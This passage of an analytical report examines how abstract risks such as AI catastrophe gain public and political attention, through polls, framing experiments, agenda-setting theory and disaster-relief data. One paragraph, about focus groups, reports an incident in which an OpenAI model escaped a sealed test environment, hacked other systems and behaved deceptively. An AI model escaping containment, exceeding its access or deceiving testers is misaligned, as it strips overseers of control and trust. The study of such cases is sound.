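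Extinction scored lower for risk than research on dread would predict. It is as catastrophic, fatal and uncontrollable as a hazard can be, yet the public gave a higher risk score to AI running companies (49). People may have rated extinction lower because they thought it unlikely, although the public's ratings of likelihood and risk were almost unrelated across all the statements.

Careless answers could be part of the explanation. The public rated the *benefit* of AI destroying humanity at −29, compared with −76 among the experts, though anyone who had thought about the question would presumably answer near the bottom of the scale. Careless or joking answers would pull the public's averages towards the middle, exaggerating the gap between the public's −20 and the experts' −76 for the likelihood of extinction. The gap is therefore poor evidence that the public takes the danger more seriously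 than experts do.

As in the Pew survey, respondents thought AI was more likely to harm others than themselves. The public thought it likely that AI would destroy many jobs (46) but unlikely that it would threaten their own professional future (−18). The gap was wider among experts (57 and −28).

None of these people rated AI on Slovic's nine scales, so any placement of it on his two factors is an inference. A system that escapes human control resembles nuclear power as people saw it in 1978, while one that reads medical scans is probably closer to an X-ray machine. "AI" covers both, and a poll about AI in general doesn't show which one a respondent has in mind.

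Perceived risk and benefit were negatively correlated across the statements in both groups (about −0.5), as the affect heuristic predicts. *Charting the AI perception gap* attributes this to a desire for consistency. People's overall view of a scenario, positive or negative, was also more closely tied to its perceived benefit than to its perceived risk. These are only correlations, but they suggest that public sentiment towards AI may depend more on what people expect to gain from it than on how dangerous they think it is.

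## Issue framing and experiments with frames for AI risk

A poll about AI in general lets respondents decide what to picture, but journalists and campaigners usually decide for their audiences. They can present AI as a threat to jobs, children, national security or human survival, and each frame suggests a different culprit and remedy. If frames have large effects, abstract risks may struggle to gain attention partly because their advocates present them badly. Experiments show that frames can change opinions about AI, usually by a few percentage points, but there is little evidence that they lead people to act.

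### Equivalence and emphasis

In *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, Brugman (2025) distinguishes two kinds of framing. An equivalence frame states the same fact in different words, as when a politician says that a third of voters oppose a policy rather than that two-thirds support it. An emphasis frame stresses one aspect of an issue over others, such as the moral or the economic consequences of homelessness.

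A 0.1% chance that Hazard B strikes in a given year is the same as a 99.9% chance that it doesn't. Changing the period also restates the same risk, so the experiments in which a 30-year figure led more people to buy flood insurance tested equivalence framing. Even an accurate restatement can convey extra information, because listeners may infer the speaker's opinion from the choice of words. For example, someone who mentions that a third of voters oppose a policy probably has doubts about it.

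About nine in ten frames in political framing experiments are emphasis frames, according to Brugman. They are closer to real political argument, but their effects are harder to interpret because the messages contain different facts. If a message about jobs worries people more than one about extinction, the framing may be the cause, or people may think that job losses are more likely. Most experiments with frames for AI risk have this problem.

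### Iyengar's television experiments

The best-known research on emphasis frames is by the political scientist Shanto Iyengar. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder found in *Experimental Demonstrations of the “Not-So-Minimal” Consequences of Television News Programs* (1982) that television news affects which problems viewers consider important. Iyengar then asked whether the way a report presents a problem also affects whom viewers hold responsible for it.

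News reports can be episodic, covering a single case or event, or thematic, covering conditions and trends. FrameWorks Institute's *Episodic vs. Thematic Stories* (2017) illustrates the difference with two news items about health care. One follows a 22-year-old man in New Jersey who had no insurance until his wife discovered that the family qualified for a state programme. The other describes a plan to repair New Hampshire's health system. A reader of the first could conclude that uninsured people should look harder for help, even though the man's employer had not covered him.

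*Television News and Citizens' Explanations of National Affairs* (Iyengar, 1987) reported experiments on how television news affects viewers' explanations of national problems. According to a set of reading notes on the paper, *Iyengar (1987) "Television News and Citizens' Explanations of National Affairs"* (2008), participants watched seven news stories, only one of which differed between groups, and then answered open-ended questions. The six other stories made the experiment's purpose harder to guess, and the open-ended questions avoided suggesting a culprit.

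Viewers who saw reports about particular poor people were more likely to hold the poor responsible for poverty. Those who saw thematic reports on poverty, crime or unemployment tended to blame societal causes, such as the economy or failed government programmes. The frame also affected how viewers judged politicians. People who saw a report about one unemployed person were more supportive of President Reagan than those who saw a report about high unemployment.

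Later experiments also covered terrorism and racial inequality. For *How Citizens Think about National Issues*, Iyengar recruited people in Suffolk County, New York, and gave them questionnaires before and after they watched videotapes. He distinguished responsibility for causing a problem from responsibility for treating it. People's judgments about both kinds of responsibility affected their opinions on all four issues, whatever their party, ideology or social class. In *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues* (1996), Iyengar concluded that television's reliance on episodic reports leads viewers to blame private individuals for poverty and terrorism, which makes it harder to hold elected officials to account.

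Not every personal story may have this effect, because viewers' explanations of poverty in these experiments also depended partly on who appeared in the episodic report, including the person's race. *Episodic and Thematic Framing Effects on the Attribution of Responsibility* (2022) points out that most evidence on episodic framing comes from experiments. At home, viewers see many reports on the same subject. Iyengar and other researchers have since called for less work on emphasis frames, because the effects of these frames are hard to distinguish from those of other kinds of media influence.

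### Who gets the blame in a story

Stories can make people care about a risk without making them agree on who should fix it. Advice to "tell a story" usually assumes that the aim is to make people care, and Ward and colleagues found slightly more concern about AI after stories about individual victims. However, if a news report describes a teenager who died after months of conversation with a chatbot, some viewers may blame the company and others may blame the parents for not noticing. Both reactions involve concern, but only the first is likely to increase demand for regulation.

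Iyengar's results for poverty may not carry over to deaths involving chatbots, where there is an obvious company to blame. Blaming an individual also doesn't always excuse the government. For example, someone can hold a terrorist entirely responsible for an attack and still expect the state to prevent the next one.

Reports about AI can also put the blame on the machine. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, warns that such descriptions can obscure the decisions of the people who build and use these systems. A headline about an AI that "decided" to deceive its testers may frighten readers, but it leaves out that a company chose to train the system and that a regulator could have intervened.

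Wording can change how people picture AI. In a pilot survey of 250 people for FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), 21% said reading a one-sentence definition had changed their understanding of AI. The two most effective definitions made people more likely to describe AI as finding patterns in data and less likely to describe it as conscious. These definitions might help a campaign about biased software, but a campaign about loss of control would also have to explain how a system that finds patterns could escape anyone's control.

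A campaigner could start with one victim, then explain how many others face the same danger and which rule would have prevented the harm. This seems sensible, but Iyengar's experiments compared episodic reports with thematic ones and did not establish that a mixture works best.

### Rival frames and fading effects

People who hear a political warning usually hear the opposing view too. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested competing frames on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. A control group read nothing, and the other participants read a statement by a fictitious politician. The pessimistic statement predicted that automation and AI would reduce the number of jobs and worsen working conditions, while the optimistic one predicted higher productivity and new jobs. A balanced statement combined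 the two.

In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The balanced statement raised demand by 4.0 points, close to the 4.1-point sum of those two effects. The good news therefore offset only part of the warning's effect.

All three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly increased support for redistribution. Some of the apparent framing effect may therefore come from mentioning the subject at all.

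Effects can also fade, as they did within about four weeks in the COVID-19 experiment by Fansher and colleagues. A bill can take years to pass, so a campaign would have to repeat its message many times, and its opponents would have the same time to repeat theirs.

### Do existential warnings distract from present harms?

Some researchers and campaigners think that warnings about extinction do damage even when people believe them. In 2023 Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, argued that putting hypothetical existential harms first draws money and legislators' attention away from people AI is already harming. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, also worried that speculative predictions would crowd out more immediate challenges. People with very different interests therefore find the claim plausible, although their agreement doesn't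 prove it.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms into steps and questions each. In one version, such talk creates hype, which distracts people by bringing in investment. But the release of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the talk of extinction, and it is not obvious why more investment should make people ignore biased software. The paper takes another version more seriously, in which technology executives use their prominence in the debate to argue for self-regulation. That could distract from present harms, although the executives might have been just as prominent without any talk of extinction.

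Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives distract people from the harms AI already causes. They ran three preregistered experiments with 10,800 participants, who read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or stressed its benefits. The participants lived in the United States and Britain, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

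Headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, such as bias and job losses. Whichever headlines they read, participants worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe.

This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among AI's dangers. It is weaker evidence about salience, because people can rate several dangers as very worrying without ranking them, as voters surveyed by Pew did with election issues. A test of distraction would be more convincing if it asked people to rank the dangers or divide a budget among them.

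Governments have to choose which AI risks to work on, because a committee can't discuss extinction and biased hiring software at the same time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence that warnings about extinction don't distract individuals from present harms, but regards their effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

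Government actions in 2023 give mixed evidence on whether warnings about extinction distract from AI's present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the most dangerous systems, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the distraction claim. At the British government's AI Safety Summit the next month, three of the four sessions on risks concerned subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that other forums were better suited to present harms, which may be true, but critics could cite the summit as an example of the distraction they feared. Neither case shows what governments would have done if nobody had warned about extinction.

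### Messages about jobs, children and extinction

Even if existential warnings don't distract people, they may be a poor way to mobilise them. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to find out which ones would best motivate people to do something, for example write to a representative or sign a petition. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

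The study used maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. A message scores above zero if people pick it as the most compelling more often than as the least compelling. This method avoids a problem with ratings, which let people give every message full marks.

Jobs scored highest on average, followed by children. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

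Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public, but their method can't establish that because it ranks messages against each other. One of the 18 messages has to come last, even if all of them would persuade people to act. A person who would sign a petition after reading any of them could give the same answers as a person who would never sign one. The test also had no group that saw no message, so it can't show whether warning people about extinction is better than showing them no message.

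They explain the ranking by saying that people respond to what is concrete and immediate. Their results only partly fit this explanation. Messages about mental health describe a harm that people can already see, yet they did badly, while messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the mental health average, and without it the theme scored about zero. With only three messages per theme, a single badly written one can change the ranking.

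Other research also found that immediacy has only a small effect. *Disentangling the Effects of Temporal Framing on Risk Perception*, a meta-analysis, compared messages about the near and distant consequences of following advice. Stressing near consequences correlated at .10 with perceived risk (about 1% of the variation) and at .07 with intentions. It had no effect on attitudes.

Job loss was the most popular theme in the test, but it could lead people to retrain instead of writing to legislators. In focus groups, people cared deeply about losing work but rarely connected the danger to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. This resembles what Iyengar found with episodic reports.

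Framing AI risk around children's safety may lead to narrow laws because it suggests a narrow problem. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over chatbots and suicide will lead to general measures, such as independent audits and safety testing before release, that also protect against catastrophe. But they acknowledge that politicians might stop at parental controls or age limits.

The organisations behind the paper have a stake in its conclusions. Three of its four authors work for either the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, or the campaign agency Blue State. The fourth works for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. These affiliations don't invalidate the results, but another team might have written stronger messages about extinction. The fieldwork took place on 20 and 21 October 2025, before the AI incidents of 2026.

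### Belief after a public talk

A headline or a one-line message gives people little reason to change their minds about extinction, and a longer argument might do better. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised objections for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

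About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

The median makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from the middle of one range (40–60%) to the middle of the next (60–80%). The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer.

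Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. The experts may have known the arguments already, but ten people are too few to conclude much from.

The audience was also far from typical. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters shown the same statement in a 2023 poll. There was no comparison group, the speaker co-wrote the study, and some people may have raised their estimates because they had just heard him argue for a high one. The study shows that beliefs can change after an hour of argument among people who chose to hear it, but it provides little evidence about people who would never have gone.

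### From concern to action

These studies are easy to misread as competing answers to one question, but they measured different things.

| Study | What participants did | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Reported their worries after reading headlines | Concern |
| Kestin and Soares | Estimated a probability before and after a talk | Belief |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Picked the most and least compelling of four messages | Stated willingness to act, compared with other messages |
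| Battiston and colleagues | Gave their views on policy, then could sign a real petition | Policy support, intention and action |

A message about extinction could therefore raise concern in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments but still come last in Trippenbach and colleagues' test, and none of these outcomes measures salience.

Only Battiston and colleagues observed political action, by offering participants a choice of three petitions on Change.org. Almost 43% said they intended to sign one, but only about 3% of the sample did, or roughly one in fourteen of those who had said they would. Having to visit another website probably put some people off, but the gap is still a reason to distrust any test that measures only intentions.

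Their statements also affected intentions differently from opinions. The balanced statement increased demand for government intervention, but reading either it or the optimistic statement lowered the share of people willing to sign a petition by about three percentage points. If the same one in fourteen followed through, actual signatures would fall by about 0.2 points, too little for a survey of this size to detect.

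### Frames for AI risk in 2026

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports two rounds of focus groups in which American conservatives and liberals reacted to a script about AI risk. The July script argued that catastrophe was plausible because the heads of AI companies had warned about it. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

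In August, the researchers replaced the executives with the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped from a sealed test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Participants who heard this account no longer saw catastrophic risk as conjecture, and many were horrified. Most had not heard of the incident before. An event that makes a risk less abstract may therefore have little effect on public opinion until someone explains what happened and why it matters.

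The comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers also changed other parts of the script, such as adding an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and the summary does not give the number of participants. The summary also reports that people in the July groups supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Advocates may therefore be able to win support for particular safety rules without first convincing people that AI could cause extinction.

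Polls give similar results, at least when they name a specific rule. In the *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters by the advocacy group AIPI, 78% preferred mandatory safety standards for the most advanced AI to no regulation, and 66% preferred them to a ban on more powerful systems. But 63% also preferred a ban to no regulation, so a politician could cite majority support for either a ban or the milder standards, depending on which alternative the question offered.

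A national security frame might appeal to conservatives, who worried more than liberals in the Engagious groups about China gaining control of advanced chips, but it could also increase demand for AI. In *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of nine countries, people who saw AI as riskier were more supportive of its military use, contrary to the study's prediction. Perhaps people who think AI is dangerous don't want to face a rival who has more of it. The study did not test a frame, so the link may have another cause. For example, some people may say AI is risky simply because they think it is powerful.

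But fear of a rival need not lead to an arms race. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people in seven countries chose between different packages of rules. On average, they preferred safety to innovation for AI in workplaces, policing and the military. They also preferred international to national rules, most clearly for military AI. Some conservative men in the Engagious groups feared that American rules would leave China unconstrained, but most of them supported a binding international agreement.

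*UK Compass*, a British campaign research study, found that only one of the frames it tested appealed to voters for both the left-wing Greens and the right-wing Reform party. That frame presented regulation as a way to rein in the power of technology billionaires. It gives voters someone to blame and the government something to do, which a warning about a machine that nobody can control does not. However, a law written to curb billionaires would not necessarily make their systems safer.

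## How issues reach the government's agenda

A legislature need not act on an issue just because its framing appeals to voters. Editors, committee chairs and officials decide which problems get policy attention, and they all have more problems than they can handle. Political scientists use the term "agenda" for the problems that officials are seriously working on. The best evidence on how publicity and elections affect that work comes from floods, earthquakes and other natural disasters. Publicity can change what governments do, sometimes a great deal, but elected officials seem to gain little from preventing disasters.

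### Limited room

In 1988 the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk argued that social problems compete for public attention because every place where people discuss them, such as a newspaper or a congressional committee, has a limited "carrying capacity". They sorted problems into three levels, as *Celebrity status* recounts. A few become celebrities, a larger number get some attention because professionals and activists keep them alive, and most stay on the margins.

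Drama helps a problem gain attention, but audiences tire of it, so advocates have to keep finding more. Without a disaster, Hazard B is unlikely to become one of the most prominent public problems, but it could still get a moderate amount of attention if enough people make a career of working on it.

Baumgartner and Jones, who had traced attention by counting hearings and news stories, applied a similar idea to governments. Governments receive far more warnings than they can act on, so officials watch a few indicators, neglect most of the others until a problem looks too large to ignore, and then often overreact. For example, if the evidence about a hazard gets worse by one unit a year but legislators act only when policy has fallen ten units behind, policy stays still for nine years and moves ten units in the tenth. On this view, a risk that has caused no disaster may wait a long time for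 attention and then get a hurried, oversized response.

### Streams and cycles

John Kingdon, another political scientist, described three "streams" that usually run separately. The problem stream contains conditions that officials have come to see as problems. The policy stream contains proposals, which experts and civil servants may develop for years before anyone asks for them. The politics stream covers elections, changes of government and the public mood. When the three meet, a "policy window" opens, and people who want a new law have a short time to push it through.

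Hazard B is weak in the problem stream because it has caused no deaths. A new government looking for ideas might still take it up if someone had a workable proposal ready. Abstract risks therefore have a better chance of reaching the agenda under Kingdon's theory than under a purely psychological account. But the theory is hard to test, because an observer can usually find a problem, a proposal and a favourable mood after any law passes.

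Downs (1972) argued that public alarm about most domestic "crises" in America follows a regular cycle more than it follows real conditions. At first, experts may be worried but the public is not. The public then discovers the problem, becomes alarmed and is very enthusiastic about solving it. People lose interest as they gradually realise what a solution would cost. In the final stage, the issue gets little attention, although agencies and programmes created while enthusiasm was high may carry on.

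Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested Downs's view that attention is temporary by tracking changes in the organisation of the US federal government. Activity rose and fell in cycles, and peaked when public concern was highest or just afterwards. That supports Downs's view, but it also means that a brief alarm can leave a lasting agency behind. Gupta and Jenkins-Smith (2015) discuss critics who argue that Downs overlooked how new institutions can keep attention on an issue.

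Hazard B may never leave the first stage of Downs's cycle. If it does, those calling for action on it should expect to have a few years at most to secure it. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, describe what can happen when that time runs out. After Hurricane Betsy hit New Orleans in 1965, the federal government expanded its work on the city's levees. The completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, and the work was still unfinished when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005.

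### Focusing events

Thomas Birkland studied focusing events, the sudden disasters that often bring an issue to notice. The public and officials learn of such an event at about the same time, so officials have little chance to manage the news. The event also gives people who already wanted a change strong evidence that existing policy has failed.

This theory is the least encouraging for Hazard B, which can't produce a focusing event of its own until it strikes. But a smaller disaster, or one elsewhere, may act as the focusing event instead. Scientists' warnings about global warming drew little public attention until the extreme heat and drought of the summer of 1988. An AI incident that does limited damage could likewise draw attention to greater dangers.

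California's flood defences are another example. Experts were calling the state's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, months before Hurricane Katrina. In 2006, 64% of California voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control, after supporters cited New Orleans in their ballot argument. In Los Angeles County, which would get little direct benefit from most of the money, 67% voted in favour.

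Most disasters don't have this effect. In Healy and Malhotra's county data, 1% more disaster damage led to 0.07% more federal relief but no significant increase in spending on preparedness. (Their method removes changes that affected the whole country in the same period, so it could miss a national programme that followed a disaster.)

### How a fear spreads

The effect of a focusing event depends partly on how people interpret it. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) explain how people talking about a danger can turn one event into a national demand for action, a process they call an availability cascade.

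Public alarm about a risk usually begins with a striking event, after which a few people say publicly that something is dangerous. Others know little about the subject, so they reasonably treat those statements as evidence and repeat them. Some people have doubts but keep quiet or join in because they don't want to seem callous. The talk makes the danger easier to bring to mind, so by the availability heuristic it seems more likely, and still more people speak up. Politicians then hear what sounds like near-unanimous alarm, although many people are only repeating what others have said.

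Sensible people can reach the wrong conclusion in this way. Suppose a site is safe, and each resident has a private clue with a two-thirds chance of being right. Residents speak in turn and follow their own clue when the evidence is evenly balanced. There is a one in nine chance that the first two both have misleading clues and call the site dangerous. The third will then agree even if her own clue suggests the site is safe, because two clues outweigh one, and everyone after her will do the same. If the first two disagree, their clues cancel out and the process starts again with the third. Overall, the neighbourhood has a one in five chance of settling on the wrong belief, however many people live there. A large neighbourhood that pooled all its clues would almost certainly get the answer right.

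Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to start cascades "availability entrepreneurs". These include environmental campaigners, but also companies that publicise enormous damages awards to win support for limits on lawsuits.

### Love Canal

Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York. The Hooker Chemical Company had filled an old canal there with more than 21,000 tons of waste. The canal overflowed in 1976 after years of heavy rain, and local newspapers began reporting residents' fears. Early in 1978 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found contamination but judged it not threatening.

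Lois Gibbs, a resident, organised petitions and protests, and later took coffins to the state capitol to keep the story in the news. Anyone who questioned the danger risked being accused of a cover-up. The governor, in a close race for re-election, agreed to relocate 239 families. In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up abandoned waste sites across the country, with $1.6 billion for the first five years. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion.

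Kuran and Sunstein consider this a costly mistake, because later studies found no abnormal health trends among the residents. But a modest rise in rare diseases is hard to detect among a few hundred families, and a national clean-up law could be worthwhile even if Love Canal was a poor reason for it. Kuran and Sunstein also accept that cascades can do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005), in *Fear of Democracy*, object more generally to Sunstein's treatment of public fears as errors, arguing that such fears often express people's cultural values.

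The law also had causes other than the cascade. The EPA had started drafting legislation on waste sites before the story broke, and both the governor and President Carter faced elections. Kingdon's three streams fit the case about as well. Kuran and Sunstein chose their examples from scares that succeeded, so these cases can't show how often campaigners try to start a cascade and fail.

Love Canal reached the national agenda without a confirmed death, which is encouraging for Hazard B, but residents there could point to a real canal and real chemicals.

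### Disasters during the Olympics

Cases like Love Canal can't establish that publicity makes governments act, because a serious problem attracts both reporters and officials. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) found a way to separate the effect of publicity from that of a problem's seriousness. They studied 5,212 natural disasters that occurred in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. American television networks covered about 10% of them, and the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance, which can help once an American ambassador declares a disaster, responded to 19%.

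The Olympics fill news bulletins but do not affect how deadly an earthquake in another country is, so if disasters during the Games get less relief, lost coverage is the likely reason. Eisensee and Strömberg also measured how crowded the news was by counting the minutes that evening bulletins spent on their top three items, averaged over the 40 days after each disaster. They compared disasters controlling for country, disaster type, year and month.

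Disasters during the Olympics were about 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and 6 points less likely to receive relief. When bulletins spent an extra 2.4 minutes on their top items, the chance of coverage fell by 4 points and the chance of relief by 3. A disaster during the Olympics had to kill about three times as many people as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief.

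These figures also give a rough estimate of how much coverage affects relief. If crowded news keeps 4 disasters in 100 from being covered and 3 in 100 from receiving relief, then a disaster that loses coverage also loses relief about three times in four. With fuller controls, Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that coverage raised the chance of relief by 68 percentage points. The standard error was 25 points, so the true effect could plausibly be as low as 20.

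This large effect is limited to disasters that make the news only when little else is happening. The 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake would have received relief whatever else was on television, and many small disasters would get none even with coverage. Across all disasters, Eisensee and Strömberg think coverage raises the chance of relief by at most 16 percentage points.

Crowded news might also affect relief by distracting officials directly. However, excluding the Olympics that caused political trouble did not weaken the result, and excluding the busiest third of news periods gave a similar, though much less precise, estimate of the effect of coverage. The evidence that coverage matters is therefore good, but the study doesn't establish why. Officials may want favourable publicity, respond to lobbying by viewers, or take coverage as a sign that the public cares. Coverage may also make the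 public care more.

### Which disasters make the news

Eisensee and Strömberg also compared types of disaster. The third column of the table shows how many people each type would have to kill, for every death in a volcanic disaster, to have the same chance of coverage.

| Type | Made the network news | Deaths needed for equal coverage | Received US relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 30% | 1 | 27% |
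| Earthquake | 33% | 2 | 21% |
| Storm | 14% | 280 | 17% |
| Flood | 9% | 674 | 22% |
| Epidemic | 2% | 1,696 | 12% |
| Drought | 4% | 2,395 | 30% |
| Food shortage | 3% | 38,920 | 13% |

The last of these ratios is very uncertain because the data contained only 38 food shortages, of which about one made the news. Moving the estimate by one standard error would change the ratio roughly fivefold. But the general pattern is clear and persists in newer data. Fetzer and Garg (2025) analysed 135 million articles published since 2016 and found that foreign disaster coverage favoured earthquakes, accidents and wildfires over floods, droughts and extreme temperatures.

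Abstractness alone can't explain the pattern, because droughts and epidemics have many past victims whom people could picture. But they lack a sudden, dramatic moment to film. Hazard A, with its ten deaths a year, might have trouble getting on the news for the same reason.

News coverage alone also doesn't determine which disasters get relief. Droughts received American help more often than volcanic disasters or earthquakes did, although they were rarely on television. They killed far more people on average, and officials evidently learned about them in other ways. The governments of the affected countries also influence relief. Grossman (2024), in *No relief*, argues that leaders who depend on foreign aid may avoid asking for help with a drought because asking makes them look incompetent.

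### Votes for relief and votes for prevention

Officials who care about publicity presumably care about votes. Healy and Malhotra tested how voters respond to disaster spending, using county results from the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared changes in the vote for the president's party with changes in federal spending on relief and on preparedness, such as flood control and emergency training.

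If disaster relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or roughly one vote for every $27,000 spent. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, and the estimate was slightly negative.

Preparedness was a much better investment than relief. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage over one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. Given sampling error, the long-run figure could be anywhere from about $3 to $27, and an additional project might prevent less damage per dollar than the average one. Even so, the federal government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief between 1985 and 2004, and only $195 million a year on preparedness.

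Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic, but their tests suggest that voters were not simply impatient. Relief spending in the year before an election won about as many votes as relief spending spread over three years. Larger preparedness projects won no more votes than smaller ones. Voters also ignored preparedness projects that began and ended within one term, so the problem was not just that presidents leave office before their projects are finished.

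Relief spending won votes when it was paid to individuals, such as farmers who had lost their crops, but not when it went to shared needs, such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, so the study can't establish whether voters would reward prevention that paid them directly. Its result may therefore reflect a preference for direct payments as much as a preference for relief over prevention.

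### The incentive against prevention

The voting results support an alternative to the psychological explanation. When prevention works, officials have no rescue to cite as justification for the spending, and opponents can call the programme a waste. Officials could therefore neglect Hazard B even if they understood its probability perfectly.

Suppose the governing party would lose ten percentage points at the next election if Hazard B struck. The chance of that in a four-year term is about 0.4%, so the expected loss is 0.04 points. Halving the hazard would reduce that loss by 0.02 points. In Healy and Malhotra's data, raising relief from $1 to $10 per person gained nearly forty times as much in the county that received it. The ten-point loss is only an assumption, but the party would have little reason to act even if the loss were much larger.

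The two accounts overlap, because the incentive depends partly on what voters notice. They differ most on how officials would respond to better information. A vivid briefing might help if officials neglect Hazard B because they can't picture it. But if they neglect it because they would get no credit for preventing it, the briefing will change little unless voters reward prevention or someone less dependent on votes controls the budget.

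Some of the clearest evidence for the incentive account comes from how governments distribute disaster relief. After allowing for damage, Healy and Malhotra found that a county received 1.8% more relief for every extra percentage point of the vote it had given the president's party at the previous election. Farkas and Kim (2025), in *Bureaucracy and Political Bias*, likewise found that a county's political alignment with the president affected how federal emergency officials dealt with its floods. Vividness can't explain this, since similar flood damage is about as vivid whichever party a county supports. But these findings concern help after a disaster, so they are only indirect evidence about why governments neglect prevention.

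The Olympics results are more ambiguous. Ignorance is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because an ambassador in the affected country can learn about an earthquake whether or not American television covers it. Concern about publicity fits the results better, but coverage could also have a psychological effect, making a disaster seem more urgent to the ambassador's superiors in Washington.

Governments sometimes spend heavily on prevention that people can see, such as airport security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Both accounts can explain this, because the attacks were vivid and the security checks let politicians show they were acting. In the late 1990s the US federal government tried to make preparedness against natural disasters more visible through Project Impact, which gave grants to 57 communities and involved local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the change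 in the Democratic vote was 1.9 percentage points more favourable in counties with participating communities than elsewhere. Democrats held the presidency, so voters may have rewarded them for the programme, but the counties could have differed in other ways.

Officials could also try to claim more credit for their successes, though Downs and Kingdon both give reason to fear that people who hear about successes will lose interest in the problem. *Stories of Policy Success and Failure* (Thorson and Pralle, 2024) reports a pilot experiment that tested this with 398 Americans. Participants read that a policy on clean water, child health or education had succeeded or failed. Those who read about a success trusted the government more to handle the issue, by about 0.45 points on a five-point scale, and considered the issue just as important. This is mildly encouraging for prevention, although it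 is harder to show people a disaster that was prevented than a cleaner river.

A stronger test would compare officials who face re-election with officials who don't, when both have the same information about the same hazard. Officials who don't face re-election should spend more on prevention if incentives are the main obstacle, but both groups should neglect the hazard if it is too abstract to hold anyone's attention.

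### Organised interests

Officials listen to other people besides voters, and most issues get little attention from voters. Suppose a rule would halve Hazard B at a cost of $2 million a year to each of ten companies. In a country of 50 million people, it would save an average of five lives a year and cut each person's yearly chance of dying by one in ten million. No citizen has much reason to write a letter about that, but each company can easily justify hiring a lobbyist. The rule could fail even if every legislator understood the hazard and most voters said they supported the rule.

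A company may find it much harder to block a rule in committee once the hazard is on the evening news and legislators expect voters to notice. Research on the US Congress suggests that how closely policy follows special interests' positions depends partly on how well informed voters are, though it can't establish that campaign money changes legislators' votes.

Low salience can also help prevention if the organised group supports it. Birkland found that in the United States, a national community of scientists and engineers used each earthquake to press for research and safer buildings. Hurricanes had no comparable community, and congressional debate after them focused more on relief. Both hazards are vivid when they strike, so vividness can't explain the difference. A similar group could do much of its work on Hazard B without waiting for a disaster, by keeping proposals ready and pressing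 for small budgets that few voters would notice.

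## Whether politicians respond as the public does

Experts who press for a small prevention budget still have to persuade politicians. If politicians share the public's biases, a vivid case should sway them much as it sways voters. Their staff, briefings and long experience might help them correct for those biases, in which case good probability estimates should be enough. Politicians could also understand a risk but neglect it because voters do. Experiments on serving politicians suggest that holding office doesn't remove ordinary biases. It is harder to establish how far politicians follow voters, and which voters they follow.

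### Members of parliament and the classic experiments

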